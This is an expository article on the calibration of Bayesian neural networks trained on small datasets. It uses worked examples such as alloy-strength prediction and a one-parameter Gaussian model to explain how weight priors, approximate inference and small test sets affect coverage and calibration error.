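# Calibration of Bayesian neural networks on small datasets, and the role of weight priors

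## Background: Bayesian neural networks and how their uncertainty is judged

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights. Ordinary training searches for one good setting of the weights and uses it for every prediction. Bayesian training starts with a distribution over possible settings, updates it with data, and averages the predictions of all the settings that remain plausible. The more these settings disagree, the wider the averaged prediction, which indicates greater uncertainty.

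The uncertainty estimates of a Bayesian neural network are most attractive when data are scarce, because a network trained on a few dozen examples can be badly wrong without any outward sign. However, these estimates may not be accurate. A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events with a 70% forecast happen about 70% of the time. Studies disagree about how well calibrated Bayesian neural networks are on small datasets, and their calibration depends in good part on the prior, the distribution that the modeller puts on the weights before seeing any data.

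### From prior to prediction

Suppose a laboratory has measured the strength of 50 alloys, each described by ten numbers, and wants to predict the strength of new ones. A small network with ten inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units and one output has 3,151 weights, counting each unit's constant offset as a weight. Fifty measurements are too few to determine them all. Around any setting of the weights that fits the measurements, there are at least 3,101 independent directions, called flat directions, in which the weights can move without changing any of the 50 fitted values to first order.

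Some flat directions don't change the function the network computes. For example, if a hidden unit passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero, doubling the weights into the unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the function the same. Other flat directions do change the function, but only between and beyond the 50 alloys. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions on every training example and very different ones on a new alloy, and the Bayesian approach is a way to measure that difference.

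It starts from a weight prior, p(w), the probability distribution on the weights w before any data arrive. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian with mean zero for each weight, and its standard deviation, σ, is the prior scale. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, a study of sampling methods, set σ to 1 by default. Then comes the likelihood, p(D | w), which is the probability of the observed data D if the weights are w. For the alloys it might be a Gaussian spread of measurement error around the network's output. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the update:

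p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator is the likelihood averaged over the whole prior. This is an integral over 3,151 dimensions that nobody can compute exactly, so researchers use the various approximate methods described below.

The likelihood is constant along a flat direction, so the posterior falls off only as fast as the prior does. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) works through the smallest example, two weights in series where only their product affects the output. If the data fit best when the product is 6, then weights of 1 and 6 fit as well as 2 and 3. The Gaussian prior favours the pair with the smaller sum of squares, which is 37 for the first pair, 13 for the second, and at its minimum 12, for two equal weights of √6. This preference doesn't affect the prediction, because the product is the same. But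 along a flat direction that does change the function, the prior alone decides between different predictions for the fifty-first alloy. A weight prior and an architecture together therefore imply a distribution over input-output functions, called the function prior, whether or not the modeller has examined it.

To predict the outcome y′ for a new input x′, one averages over the posterior:

p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | D) dw

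In practice, a computer estimates the posterior predictive distribution by drawing weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, running the network once with each, and taking the plain average of the predicted distributions.

That average includes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the outcomes themselves. The same alloy, tested twice, breaks at slightly different loads, and more data of the same kind will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right function, and more data would reduce it. When each sampled network predicts a mean and a variance, the average of the variances is the aleatoric part and the variance of the means is the epistemic part, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) derives in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, which is university lecture notes. For example, three sampled networks might predict strengths of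 480, 540 and 600 megapascals for a new alloy, each with a noise standard deviation of 30. The aleatoric variance is 900 and the epistemic variance is 2,400, so the total standard deviation is about 57. A 95% interval then extends about 113 megapascals either side of 540, compared with 59 for noise alone.

Epistemic uncertainty should grow as the training set shrinks. It should also be larger for out-of-distribution inputs, which do not resemble the training examples, than for in-distribution inputs. Far from the training examples, however, there is no data to check its size against, and the prior has the most influence.

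### Ways of fitting the network

The cheapest method is maximum a posteriori (MAP) training, which keeps only the single most probable weight setting. Maximising the posterior is the same as minimising its negative logarithm. For a Gaussian prior that is

−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) + ‖w‖² / (2σ²) + constant

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on forecasting El Niño, goes through the derivation line by line. The first term on the right is the ordinary training loss. The second is weight decay, the penalty on large weights that practitioners have long added to the loss to prevent overfitting, and its strength is 1/(2σ²). A prior scale of 1 gives a strength of 0.5, and a prior scale of 0.1 gives 50.

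That strength applies to a loss summed over the training examples, but most software averages the loss, and the difference matters a good deal on small datasets. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, write the penalty for an averaged loss as (λ/2)‖w‖², with λ = 1/(Nσ²) for N training labels. They trained networks to score sleep stages in rodents, using 3,537,813 labels. For one of their two networks they chose λ = 0.001, which corresponds to a prior scale of about 0.017. With 50 labels, the same λ would correspond to a prior scale of about 4.5, more than 200 times as wide. Like most people, they chose λ because it gave the best score on validation data, not because it expressed a belief about the weights.

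The equivalence also depends on the optimiser. *Regularização, aprendizagem profunda e interdisciplinaridade em problemas inversos mal-postos* (2025) notes that weight decay and a squared-weight penalty coincide under plain stochastic gradient descent but not under Adam, which rescales each weight's step. Weight decay with Adam may therefore not correspond exactly to a Gaussian prior.

MAP training discards epistemic uncertainty. It replaces the posterior with a single point, so the averaging integral returns the output of one network and the variance of the means is zero. A MAP-trained network can still output a noise level or class probabilities, but these are computed as if its function were certainly correct. In the alloy example, MAP training could give the 59-megapascal interval but not the 113-megapascal one.

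Mean-field variational inference (mean-field VI) keeps a distribution, though a simplified one. It approximates the posterior by a distribution q in which every weight is independent of the others, usually a Gaussian with its own mean mⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ for weight j. The alloy network then has 6,302 numbers to fit instead of 3,151. A Gaussian with all the correlations between weights would need nearly five million. The fit maximises the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

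ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

The first term is the expected data fit, the log-likelihood averaged over networks drawn from q. It is high when nearly every draw fits the data, so it pushes q towards good settings and, where the data constrain a weight, towards small sⱼ. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior, a measure of how far q has moved from p, which is zero only when the two are identical. For Gaussians it is a sum with one contribution per weight:

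log(σ/sⱼ) + (sⱼ² + mⱼ²)/(2σ²) − 1/2

The term mⱼ²/(2σ²) is weight decay again. The other terms penalize any sⱼ that differs from the prior scale σ. A weight that the data don't inform can stay at mⱼ = 0 and sⱼ = σ, where its penalty is zero. With 50 alloys, the objective has 50 log-likelihood terms and 3,151 of these penalties.

The name "lower bound" comes from the identity log p(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior). Since the KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(D). The left side does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO reduces the divergence between q and the true posterior by the same amount. The independence assumption limits how close q can get. In the example of the two weights with a product of 6, raising one weight means lowering the other, and a distribution that treats them as independent cannot represent this relationship.

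*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) dates Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for networks to Radford Neal in 1995, practical variational inference to Alex Graves in 2011 and deep ensembles to 2017. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves a point through the space of weights like a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. It gives the point a fresh random push at intervals and records positions along the way as samples. If run for long enough, it gives the exact posterior, which is why *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) uses it as a gold standard. However, it takes a lot of computation, and Sommer and colleagues warn that even its best-known automatic variant does not adequately explore the many separate peaks of a network's posterior. The Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian around the MAP solution, with a width that depends on how sharply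 the log posterior curves there. The full table of curvatures is too big for large networks, so Sørensen and colleagues, for instance, apply the method only to the last layer. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, typically five or ten, trained from different random starts. It is hard to beat in practice, although *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for sampling methods, points out that it is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

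Any of these posteriors can be sharpened or flattened on purpose. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, define the posterior at temperature T as

p_T(w | D) ∝ [p(D | w) p(w)]^(1/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. A T below 1 gives a cold posterior, which concentrates on the most probable weights and becomes MAP training as T approaches zero. For a Gaussian posterior, the variance is multiplied by T, so T = 0.25 halves every standard deviation. The exponent also applies to the prior and narrows it in the same proportion. Some researchers apply it only to the likelihood, which leaves the prior unchanged and gives a different model. Researchers have often found that networks predict better at T below 1. This is called the cold posterior effect, and it is hard to reconcile with the belief that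 the prior and likelihood are correct.

### Coverage, calibration error and likelihood

Averaging predictions over the exact posterior guarantees calibration only on average, over problems that the prior and likelihood describe correctly. On a real problem, calibration has to be checked on a set of forecasts, because a single outcome can't show whether a 70% forecast was calibrated.

For numerical predictions, the usual check is coverage, the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value. If 95% intervals for 200 new alloys contain the measured strength 176 times, coverage is 88%, so the intervals are too narrow and the model is overconfident. Coverage of 99% would indicate that the model is underconfident. Valdenegro-Toro regards overconfidence as more dangerous because it gives a false sense of security, but underconfidence is also a problem, because a laboratory that cannot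 rule out any alloys must test them all.

For classification the common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top class. One sorts the test cases into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

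Here is an invented set of 100 test cases with two possible classes.

| Confidence bin | Cases | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 10 | 0.55 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 10 | 0.65 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 20 | 0.75 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 0.85 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 40 | 0.96 | 34 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.044 |
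| All | 100 | 0.82 | 74 | 0.74 | | 0.094 |

The ECE is 0.094. The classifier is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other four. ECE does not show this difference because it ignores the sign of each gap, but a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, does.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL), which needs no bins, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose that all 40 cases in the top bin had a confidence of exactly 0.96. Each of the 34 correct answers contributes 0.04 and each of the six wrong ones contributes 3.22, for an average of 0.52. If the classifier had reported 0.85, its actual accuracy in that bin, the same answers would have averaged 0.42. NLL is a proper scoring rule, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. Its weakness is that it penalizes confident mistakes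 heavily. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) notes that single data points can have a large effect on the total, and that a probability of zero for the right answer makes it infinite.

A forecast can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If the two classes in the invented example are equally common, a classifier that answers 50% every time has a true calibration error of zero but is no better than a coin toss. A model that gives every alloy the same interval, from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of all alloy strengths, has 95% coverage but gives no information about any particular alloy. Statisticians call the missing quality resolution or sharpness. NLL reflects this quality and ECE does not. The 50% classifier has an NLL of 0.69, which is worse than the overconfident classifier's NLL of about 0.60 in the table. The overconfident classifier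 is preferable despite its miscalibration, so a claim that a method "improves calibration" means little without a score that also reflects accuracy.

### When the test set is small too

People with few training examples usually have few test examples as well, which limits what they can learn about calibration. A perfectly calibrated classifier that reported the same confidences on the 100 cases in the table would have a true accuracy in each bin equal to the mean confidence. With only ten or twenty cases in a bin, though, the observed accuracy would seldom match the true accuracy exactly. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, these chance differences would accumulate instead of cancelling, and the classifier would have an ECE of about 0.063 on average. The 0.094 in the table is therefore much weaker evidence of miscalibration than it first appears.

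*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for the version of ECE that squares the gaps, the binned estimate is inherently biased, and that the bias fades only when the bins are few relative to the test cases. Lane reports that, for a model whose calibration does not change, ECE falls as the test set grows and rises as the number of bins grows. ECE figures from test sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and a method can look worse than its rival simply because it was tested on less data.

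Using fewer bins can hide calibration errors. If half the cases in a wide bin are overconfident by 0.1 and half are underconfident by 0.1, the gap for the bin is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) shows that this averaging can only lower the apparent error, while adding bins leaves fewer test cases in each. Once the bins are fine enough to reveal a calibration error, the signal available to a calibration test is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of bins, so quadrupling the bins halves the signal. Some estimators subtract the expected bias or choose the number of bins from the data. Even with these, according to Lane, it takes at least 500 test cases to detect a calibration error of 10% reliably, and 10,000 to detect one of 2%.

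Coverage has no bins, but it has a similar problem in the tails. With 50 test cases, a perfect 95% interval should miss two or three, about one at each end, so the assessment of each tail depends on one or two alloys. With 20 test cases, intervals whose true coverage is only 85% will still contain 19 or all 20 of the results about 18% of the time. The predicted interval can also be imprecise. If someone represents the posterior by 30 sampled networks and reads the interval directly from their predictions, each 2.5% tail corresponds to less than one network.

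For small test sets, Lane relays a recommendation to report the root Brier score (the square root of the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes) alongside any binned measure, because it is steadier. Resampling the test cases many times and recomputing the metric shows how much it could vary by chance, but more test data is better. A benchmark can use 50 examples from a large labelled collection for training and thousands of the others for testing, so its calibration figures can be precise even though its training sets are tiny. A laboratory with only 50 alloys cannot do this. If it holds back ten of them for testing, 95% intervals that really cover only 80% of results will still contain all ten about one time in nine.

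## When a Bayesian prediction is calibrated, and what a wrong prior does to it

A Bayesian method with the right prior, the right likelihood and exact computation is provably calibrated with any number of measurements, even none, so a small dataset does not by itself cause bad uncertainty estimates.

### Calibration on average over the prior

Suppose that nature draws an unknown quantity θ from the prior p(θ) and then generates data D from the likelihood p(D | θ). An analyst who knows both distributions computes the exact posterior and reports a 95% credible interval C(D), meaning an interval that holds 95% of the posterior probability. Over many repetitions, each with a new θ and new data, the share of intervals that contain the true θ is

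P(θ ∈ C(D)) = ∫ p(D) [ ∫_C(D) p(θ | D) dθ ] dD = ∫ p(D) · 0.95 dD = 0.95

The inner integral equals 0.95 for every possible dataset because the analyst built the interval that way. The first equality holds because drawing θ and then D gives the same joint distribution as drawing D and then θ from the posterior. The true value is therefore another draw from the analyst's posterior. The derivation doesn't depend on the sample size, so fewer data make the posterior wider and the intervals longer, but the intervals contain the truth at the same rate.

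Here θ can be anything the model determines, such as a network's output for the fifty-first alloy. The same argument works for a new measurement and for class probabilities. In *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*, a note for particle physicists, Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) derive the result from the opposite direction, starting with a fixed true value. They calculate how often the interval would contain that value, then average this coverage over the prior. Swapping the order of the sum and the integral shows that the average is exactly the nominal level.

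The proof uses three assumptions, so miscalibration has three possible causes:

- **A wrong prior.** The truths that arise in practice do not follow p(θ).
- **A wrong likelihood.** The data do not arise in the way p(D | θ) describes, for instance because the noise is larger than assumed.
- **Approximate inference.** The reported interval does not hold 95% of the exact posterior.

Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate posterior recalibration*, also conclude that calibration is a concern only if the prior, the data model or the computation might be wrong. They do not include scarce data among these reasons, although scarce data can make a wrong prior matter much more.

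Approximate inference is the easiest of the three to test separately, because one can simulate data for which the prior and likelihood are correct. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) draw a true parameter value from the prior, generate data from it, run the inference method on the data, and count how many of L posterior samples fall below the true value. If the inference is exact, the count is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to L, because the true value and the samples come from the same distribution. If the counts from repeated simulations pile up at both ends of this range, the posteriors are too narrow.

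Cai and colleagues ran this test with 1,000 simulated truths on a textbook model of effects in eight schools. HMC passed, but a fast variational method failed, and they had to widen its 95% intervals by a factor of 2.41 to bring coverage to 94.9%. As Talts and colleagues point out, passing the test is no evidence about the other two causes, because an algorithm can work perfectly on a model that doesn't describe the world.

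### One unknown, measured n times

The effect of a wrong prior is easiest to see with a single unknown, θ. An analyst measures θ n times with Gaussian noise of variance 1 and assumes that θ comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ², but the true values of θ have variance τ₀². The likelihood is correct and the posterior is exact, so only the prior can be wrong.

The posterior is Gaussian, and its precision (one over its variance) is the sum of n from the data and 1/τ² from the prior. The prior therefore counts as much as 1/τ² extra measurements that all came out at zero. The data's share of the total is

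B = n / (n + 1/τ²) = nτ² / (nτ² + 1)

The posterior mean is Bȳ, where ȳ is the average measurement, and the posterior variance is B/n. The actual error splits into two independent parts, the noise in ȳ and the pull towards zero:

Bȳ − θ = B(ȳ − θ) − (1 − B)θ

Its mean square is B²/n + (1 − B)²τ₀². Dividing this by the stated variance B/n gives

actual / stated = B + (1 − B) · τ₀²/τ²

This ratio is a weighted average of 1 and τ₀²/τ², the factor by which the prior variance is wrong. If τ² = τ₀², the ratio is 1 at every n, consistent with the proof. The coverage of a nominal 95% interval is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies within 1.96/√ratio of zero. The table sets τ₀² = 1 and compares a prior that is too narrow with one that is too wide.

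| n | Prior's share, 1 − B (τ² = 0.1) | Stated standard deviation (τ² = 0.1) | Actual root-mean-square error (τ² = 0.1) | Coverage (τ² = 0.1) | Coverage (τ² = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.289 | 0.842 | 50% | 95.5% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 60% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.095 | 0.129 | 85% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.031 | 0.033 | 94% | 95.0% |

With two measurements, the narrow prior has five times the weight of the data, and the 95% intervals miss the true value half the time. The prior's influence fades as n grows, because its weight stays equal to that of ten measurements while the weight of the data increases, but this can be slow. With 100 measurements, coverage is still only 85%, because the prior keeps 9% of the weight and its variance is ten times too small. With a prior variance of 0.01, reaching 85% would take 12,000 measurements.

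The wide prior does almost no harm here. It carries as much weight as a tenth of a measurement, and at n = 2 its intervals are only about 20% longer than those from the correct prior. This is a good argument for wide priors when the data inform every unknown, but in large networks they don't.

Measurement noise can hide much of the miscalibration caused by a wrong prior. The narrow prior's intervals for θ cover 50% at n = 2, but its intervals for a new measurement of θ cover 88%, because most of their width comes from the noise, which the model specifies correctly. Test sets usually contain noisy outcomes rather than values of the underlying function, so coverage on them can look tolerable even when the model's epistemic uncertainty is far too small.

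The same example can show the other two causes. MAP training is an extreme form of approximate inference. Suppose the prior is right, with τ² = τ₀² = 1, and n = 2. The exact predictive variance for a new measurement is 1 for the noise plus 1/3 for the uncertainty about θ. MAP training keeps only the noise variance, so its 95% interval covers 91% of new measurements. For θ, it gives a single point, which has zero coverage. By n = 100, the omitted variance is only about 0.01, and MAP's coverage of new measurements is 94.9%.

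With a wrong likelihood, by contrast, more data can make calibration worse. If the noise variance is 4 but the analyst assumes 1, coverage of θ under the correct prior is 74% at n = 2 and falls towards 67% as n grows. This happens because the posterior depends less on the correct prior and more on the wrong likelihood as measurements accumulate.

Errors from different causes can also cancel. If the analyst who uses MAP assumes a noise variance of 4/3 instead of 1, coverage of new measurements at n = 2 returns to about 95%, although both the likelihood and the inference are now wrong. At n = 100, the same settings give nearly 98% coverage. Good coverage at one sample size is weak evidence that the model is right, and a method tuned at one size may be miscalibrated at another.

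### Coverage for a single truth

The proof guarantees 95% coverage on average over truths drawn from the prior, which is weaker than guaranteeing it for each truth. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* also distinguishes prior-averaged from pointwise coverage. In the example with the correct prior and two measurements, the intervals cover 98% of the time if θ is 0, 95% if it is 1, 84% if it is 2 and 61% if it is 3. Coverage still averages 95% over the prior because values near 0 are common and values near 3 are rare. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to building and checking models, also says to expect overcoverage when a simulated truth is at the centre of the prior.

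Checking a method against a single true parameter value is therefore a poor test. Talts and colleagues give an example where the true θ is 0 and one unlucky measurement is 2.1. Correct code estimates θ as 1.05. Faulty code that multiplies both the prior variance and the noise variance by ten gives the same estimate with an interval about three times as long, so it appears to recover the true value better.

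Whether average coverage is good enough depends on how people use the method. Heinrich and colleagues call it "of academic rather than practical interest" for a flat prior, because enormous values that no experimenter expects then dominate the average. They also warn that Bayesian 95% intervals can, in some problems, have zero coverage for particular true values. Bayarri and Berger (2004), in *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, defend the average using a 95% interval for a success probability estimated from 50 trials. Its coverage is 100% when the true probability is 0 and drops to 88.4% when it is 0.049, so strictly read, it is an 88.4% interval. But averaged over a neighbourhood of each value, coverage stays close to 95%, and Bayarri and Berger argue that someone who applies the procedure to many different problems will experience this average coverage.

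*Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) describes a laboratory that studies one parameter after another. If the investigator's prior matches the distribution that generates the parameters, the laboratory's intervals have the right coverage over the whole series. For neural networks, the series consists of different prediction problems, each with its own true function. A test on one dataset checks coverage for only one true function, however many test points it includes, because the errors at all those points come from the same fitted posterior. Such a test can show overcoverage or undercoverage even when nothing is wrong with the model, so several datasets are better evidence than one large one.

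Averaging only over truths that fit the observed data does not always strengthen the calibration guarantee. Cai and colleagues tried this for one measurement with τ² = 1. They drew truths from the posterior instead of the prior, simulated new data, refitted the model, and corrected for the miscalibration they found. For a measurement of y, the correct posterior has mean y/2 and standard deviation 0.71, but the "corrected" one has mean 3y/4 and standard deviation 0.61. The correction wrongly weakened the prior's influence and made the intervals too narrow. Cai and colleagues suggest that the method may still work for models with many similar groups, because the groups act as repetitions.

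### When the data cannot outweigh the prior

In the one-parameter example, n grows while the number of unknowns stays at one. Suppose instead that a laboratory measures many unknowns, twice each. With the narrow prior, coverage is 50% whether there is one unknown with two measurements or a million unknowns with two million measurements. The prior's effect on coverage depends on the amount of data per unknown, and large-sample theorems showing that the prior's influence fades assume that this amount grows without limit. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* sets those theorems aside because the likelihood never comes to dominate the prior in the problems it considers.

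A network with more weights than data has unknowns that receive no data at all. The alloy network of the previous section has at least 3,101 flat directions for its 50 measurements. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* approximates the posterior by a Gaussian whose precision matrix is

JᵀJ/s² + I/σ²

where J holds the derivatives of the fitted values with respect to the weights, s² is the noise variance and σ is the prior scale. Along a flat direction the first term contributes nothing, so the posterior variance is σ², the same as before any data arrived. In the notation of the example, B = 0 and the ratio of actual to stated variance is τ₀²/τ². The narrow prior now covers 46%. The wide prior is no longer harmless either: its intervals are more than three times as long as they should be and practically always contain the truth.

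The network still learns from its data. The same work drew up to ten million posterior samples for a network with four hidden layers and found that individual weights in the middle layers had nearly the same distribution as under the prior. The correlations between weights still had a rich structure, because the data constrain combinations of weights but leave individual weights free. Calibration suffers only if the data don't determine some combinations that affect predictions and the function prior is wrong about them.

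To find out whether such directions matter, Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, set up a network whose predictive distribution they could write down exactly. It has d inputs, one hidden layer of p units, and a Gaussian prior on the output weights. For the inner weights, between the inputs and the hidden units, they replaced the usual Gaussian prior with a list of 200,000 fixed settings drawn from it, all equally probable. Once the inner weights are fixed, the output weights enter linearly, and Bayesian linear regression gives an exact Gaussian prediction. The full prediction is a mixture of these Gaussians:

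p(y′ | x′, D) = Σⱼ P(setting j | D) · N(y′; μⱼ, vⱼ)

The probability of each setting is proportional to its marginal likelihood, which is the probability it gave to the training outcomes, averaged over the output weights. No sampling is needed after that. One can count the settings that still have a noticeable probability, which Fisher and Marzouk define as more than one in a million, and check whether their predictions for a new input agree.

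The experiments used 10, 100 and 1,000 inputs, with n and p each between half and twice the number of inputs. With 10 inputs, up to 98% of the settings still counted after training at some sizes. With more inputs and n close to p, often only one setting still counted and the prediction had a single peak. Many settings still counted when p was well above n, because the output weights could then fit the data whatever the inner weights were. Many also counted when n was well above p, because they all fitted about equally badly. Predictions tended to be narrower when fewer settings counted, and the variance tended to fall as n rose.

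Fisher and Marzouk suspect that this apparent fading of the prior is partly an artefact. A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units has 10,000 inner weights, and 200,000 points cover a 10,000-dimensional space very thinly. A single point may come out best only because the 200,000 don't include others that are equally good.

They therefore worked out, partly by conjecture, which hidden-unit outputs would give the highest marginal likelihood, and constructed 1,000 different settings of the inner weights that produce such outputs. All 1,000 have the same training error and marginal likelihood, so the training data cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions for new inputs nevertheless differed, often forming several distinct peaks, including at n = p, where the random list had given only one peak. When n, p and d grew in proportion, with the ratio of hidden units to data fixed, the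 variance of the predictive distribution increased.

The number of weights per training example helps to explain this. With 70 examples, 100 inputs and 170 hidden units, the network has 17,170 weights, or about 245 per example. If all three numbers are ten times larger, there are about 2,430 weights per example, so there is less data per weight even though the dataset is larger.

Fisher and Marzouk conclude that in a large network the data may not remove the prior's influence, and that approximations built around one good setting of the weights will be overconfident. I find the claim about approximations more convincing than their further suggestion that the full Bayesian prediction may be poorly calibrated.

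These experiments measured how wide the predictions are, not how often they contain the true value. By the averaging proof, a prediction that stays wide is still calibrated if the prior is right, so the width shows only that the prior still influences the prediction. It is also somewhat uncertain how often a network with an ordinary Gaussian prior would reach the constructed settings, because the weights in those settings spread slightly more widely than draws from that prior, and the comparison did not include correlations between weights.

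The result also depends on the network growing along with the data. In the simpler setting of recovering a signal from white noise, some Gaussian priors give credible sets whose coverage of a fixed truth tends to zero as data accumulate, and a slightly rougher prior can repair this. A prior can also limit the size of the network. *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction* (2026) puts a prior with a mean of about two on the number of hidden units, and shows that the posterior converges to the true function almost as fast as any method can guarantee. In its simulations with rougher target functions, the average error fell 40%, from 0.085 with 64 examples to 0.051 with 512, which is somewhat slower than the theoretical rate. This error measures distance from the truth, not the coverage of the intervals.

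## What a weight prior implies about functions, and why it is hard to choose

A modeller chooses a distribution over weights, but calibration depends on the prior over functions that this distribution implies. A weight prior that looks vague can encode quite specific assumptions about functions, and those assumptions change with the size of the network.

### From weights to outputs

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of H units, one output and no biases (the constant offsets). Hidden unit j computes a weighted sum uⱼ·x of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight vⱼ. Practitioners call the replacement rule ReLU, for rectified linear unit. The output is

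f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ · max(0, uⱼ·x)

Suppose all weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and that the prior variance is σᵤ² for the input weights and σᵥ² for the output weights. For a fixed input x, the sum uⱼ·x is then Gaussian with variance σᵤ²‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared inputs. Half of its probability lies below zero, where ReLU removes it, so the mean square of what remains is σᵤ²‖x‖²/2. Multiplying by vⱼ multiplies this by σᵥ². The H terms are uncorrelated, because the output weights are independent with mean zero, so their variances add up:

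Var f(x) = H σᵥ² σᵤ² ‖x‖² / 2

With 100 hidden units, prior variances of 1 and a squared input norm of 10, the output variance is 500 and the standard deviation is about 22. A squared norm of 10 is typical for ten inputs that each have mean zero and variance one.

Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, show that the output variance is (m/2)^(L−1) for a network with L layers of weights, m units in each hidden layer, unit-variance weights and an input of norm 1. They point out that this seemingly innocent standard prior can make the output variance extremely high. The alloy network of the first section has ten inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units, so without its biases it has an output variance of 25² × 10 = 6,250 and a standard deviation of 79. If the laboratory rescales its measured strengths to a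 standard deviation of 1, a typical function from the prior predicts strengths dozens of standard deviations away from any real alloy. The 50 measurements rule out such values near the measured alloys, but not necessarily elsewhere.

### Saturated class probabilities

In a two-class problem, the network converts its output f into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) for the first class. This probability is above 99% when f exceeds 4.6 and below 1% when f is under −4.6. With a standard deviation of 22 for f, 84% of the functions drawn from the prior give one class a probability above 99% at a given input, treating the output as Gaussian, which is nearly right at this width. Dividing the output-weight variance by the width, so that σᵥ² is 1/100 instead of 1, lowers the output variance to 5 and this share to about 4%.

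The average prediction over draws is 50% under both priors, so someone who checked only this average before training would miss the problem and conclude that both priors are neutral. The average is 50% because reversing the signs of all output weights turns f into −f without changing the prior density. For every function that gives the first class 99.9% probability, an equally probable one gives the second class 99.9%.

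The two priors lead to different predictions after the first label. If a prior favors functions that give one class a probability near 1 at x, observing one example of the first class there leaves most of the probability on functions that strongly predict that class. The probability that a second label at x agrees with the first is 1 − 2E[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the first class at x and the expectation is over the prior. The table compares the two priors with a third under which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

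| Prior at the input x | Functions more than 99% sure | Prediction with no labels | After one label | After three labels of the same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output standard deviation 22 | 84% | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Output standard deviation 2.2 | 4% | 50% | 72% | 85% |
| Uniform class probability | 2% | 50% | 67% | 80% |

Whether 96% is overconfident depends on the problem. If the input almost determines the class, as with clear photographs of cats and dogs, one label is strong evidence about the next one and 96% may be about right. If the classes overlap and the true class probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the right figure is 67%, so the wide prior is overconfident by 29 percentage points. Contradictory labels quickly reduce this overconfidence. After four labels of one class and one of the other at the same input, the wide prior gives about 80% to the majority class.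 However, most datasets contain each input only once, so contradictory labels can come only from similar inputs.

A label's effect on the prediction at another input depends on the correlation between the outputs at the two inputs. For this network the correlation is (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π, where θ is the angle between the inputs. It is 1 for inputs in the same direction, 0.61 at 60 degrees and 0.32 at a right angle. One label at x therefore raises the probability of the same class at an input 60 degrees away to about 71% under the wide prior and 63% under the narrow one. The width of the prior matters most close to the training examples, where the functions that fit the labels agree. Farther away the functions disagree, so their average prediction is closer to 50% even though each is nearly certain.

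### The infinite-width limit

Dividing the output-weight variance by the width H also keeps the function prior stable as the network gets wider. The output is a sum of H independent terms, each with a small share of a fixed total variance, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, which means the function prior approaches a Gaussian process. Radford Neal proved this for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and later work extended it to deep networks.

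The limit makes exact Bayesian inference easy. For a regression on 50 alloys with Gaussian noise, the posterior can be computed with linear algebra on the 50 × 50 matrix of prior covariances between the outputs, without sampling weights.

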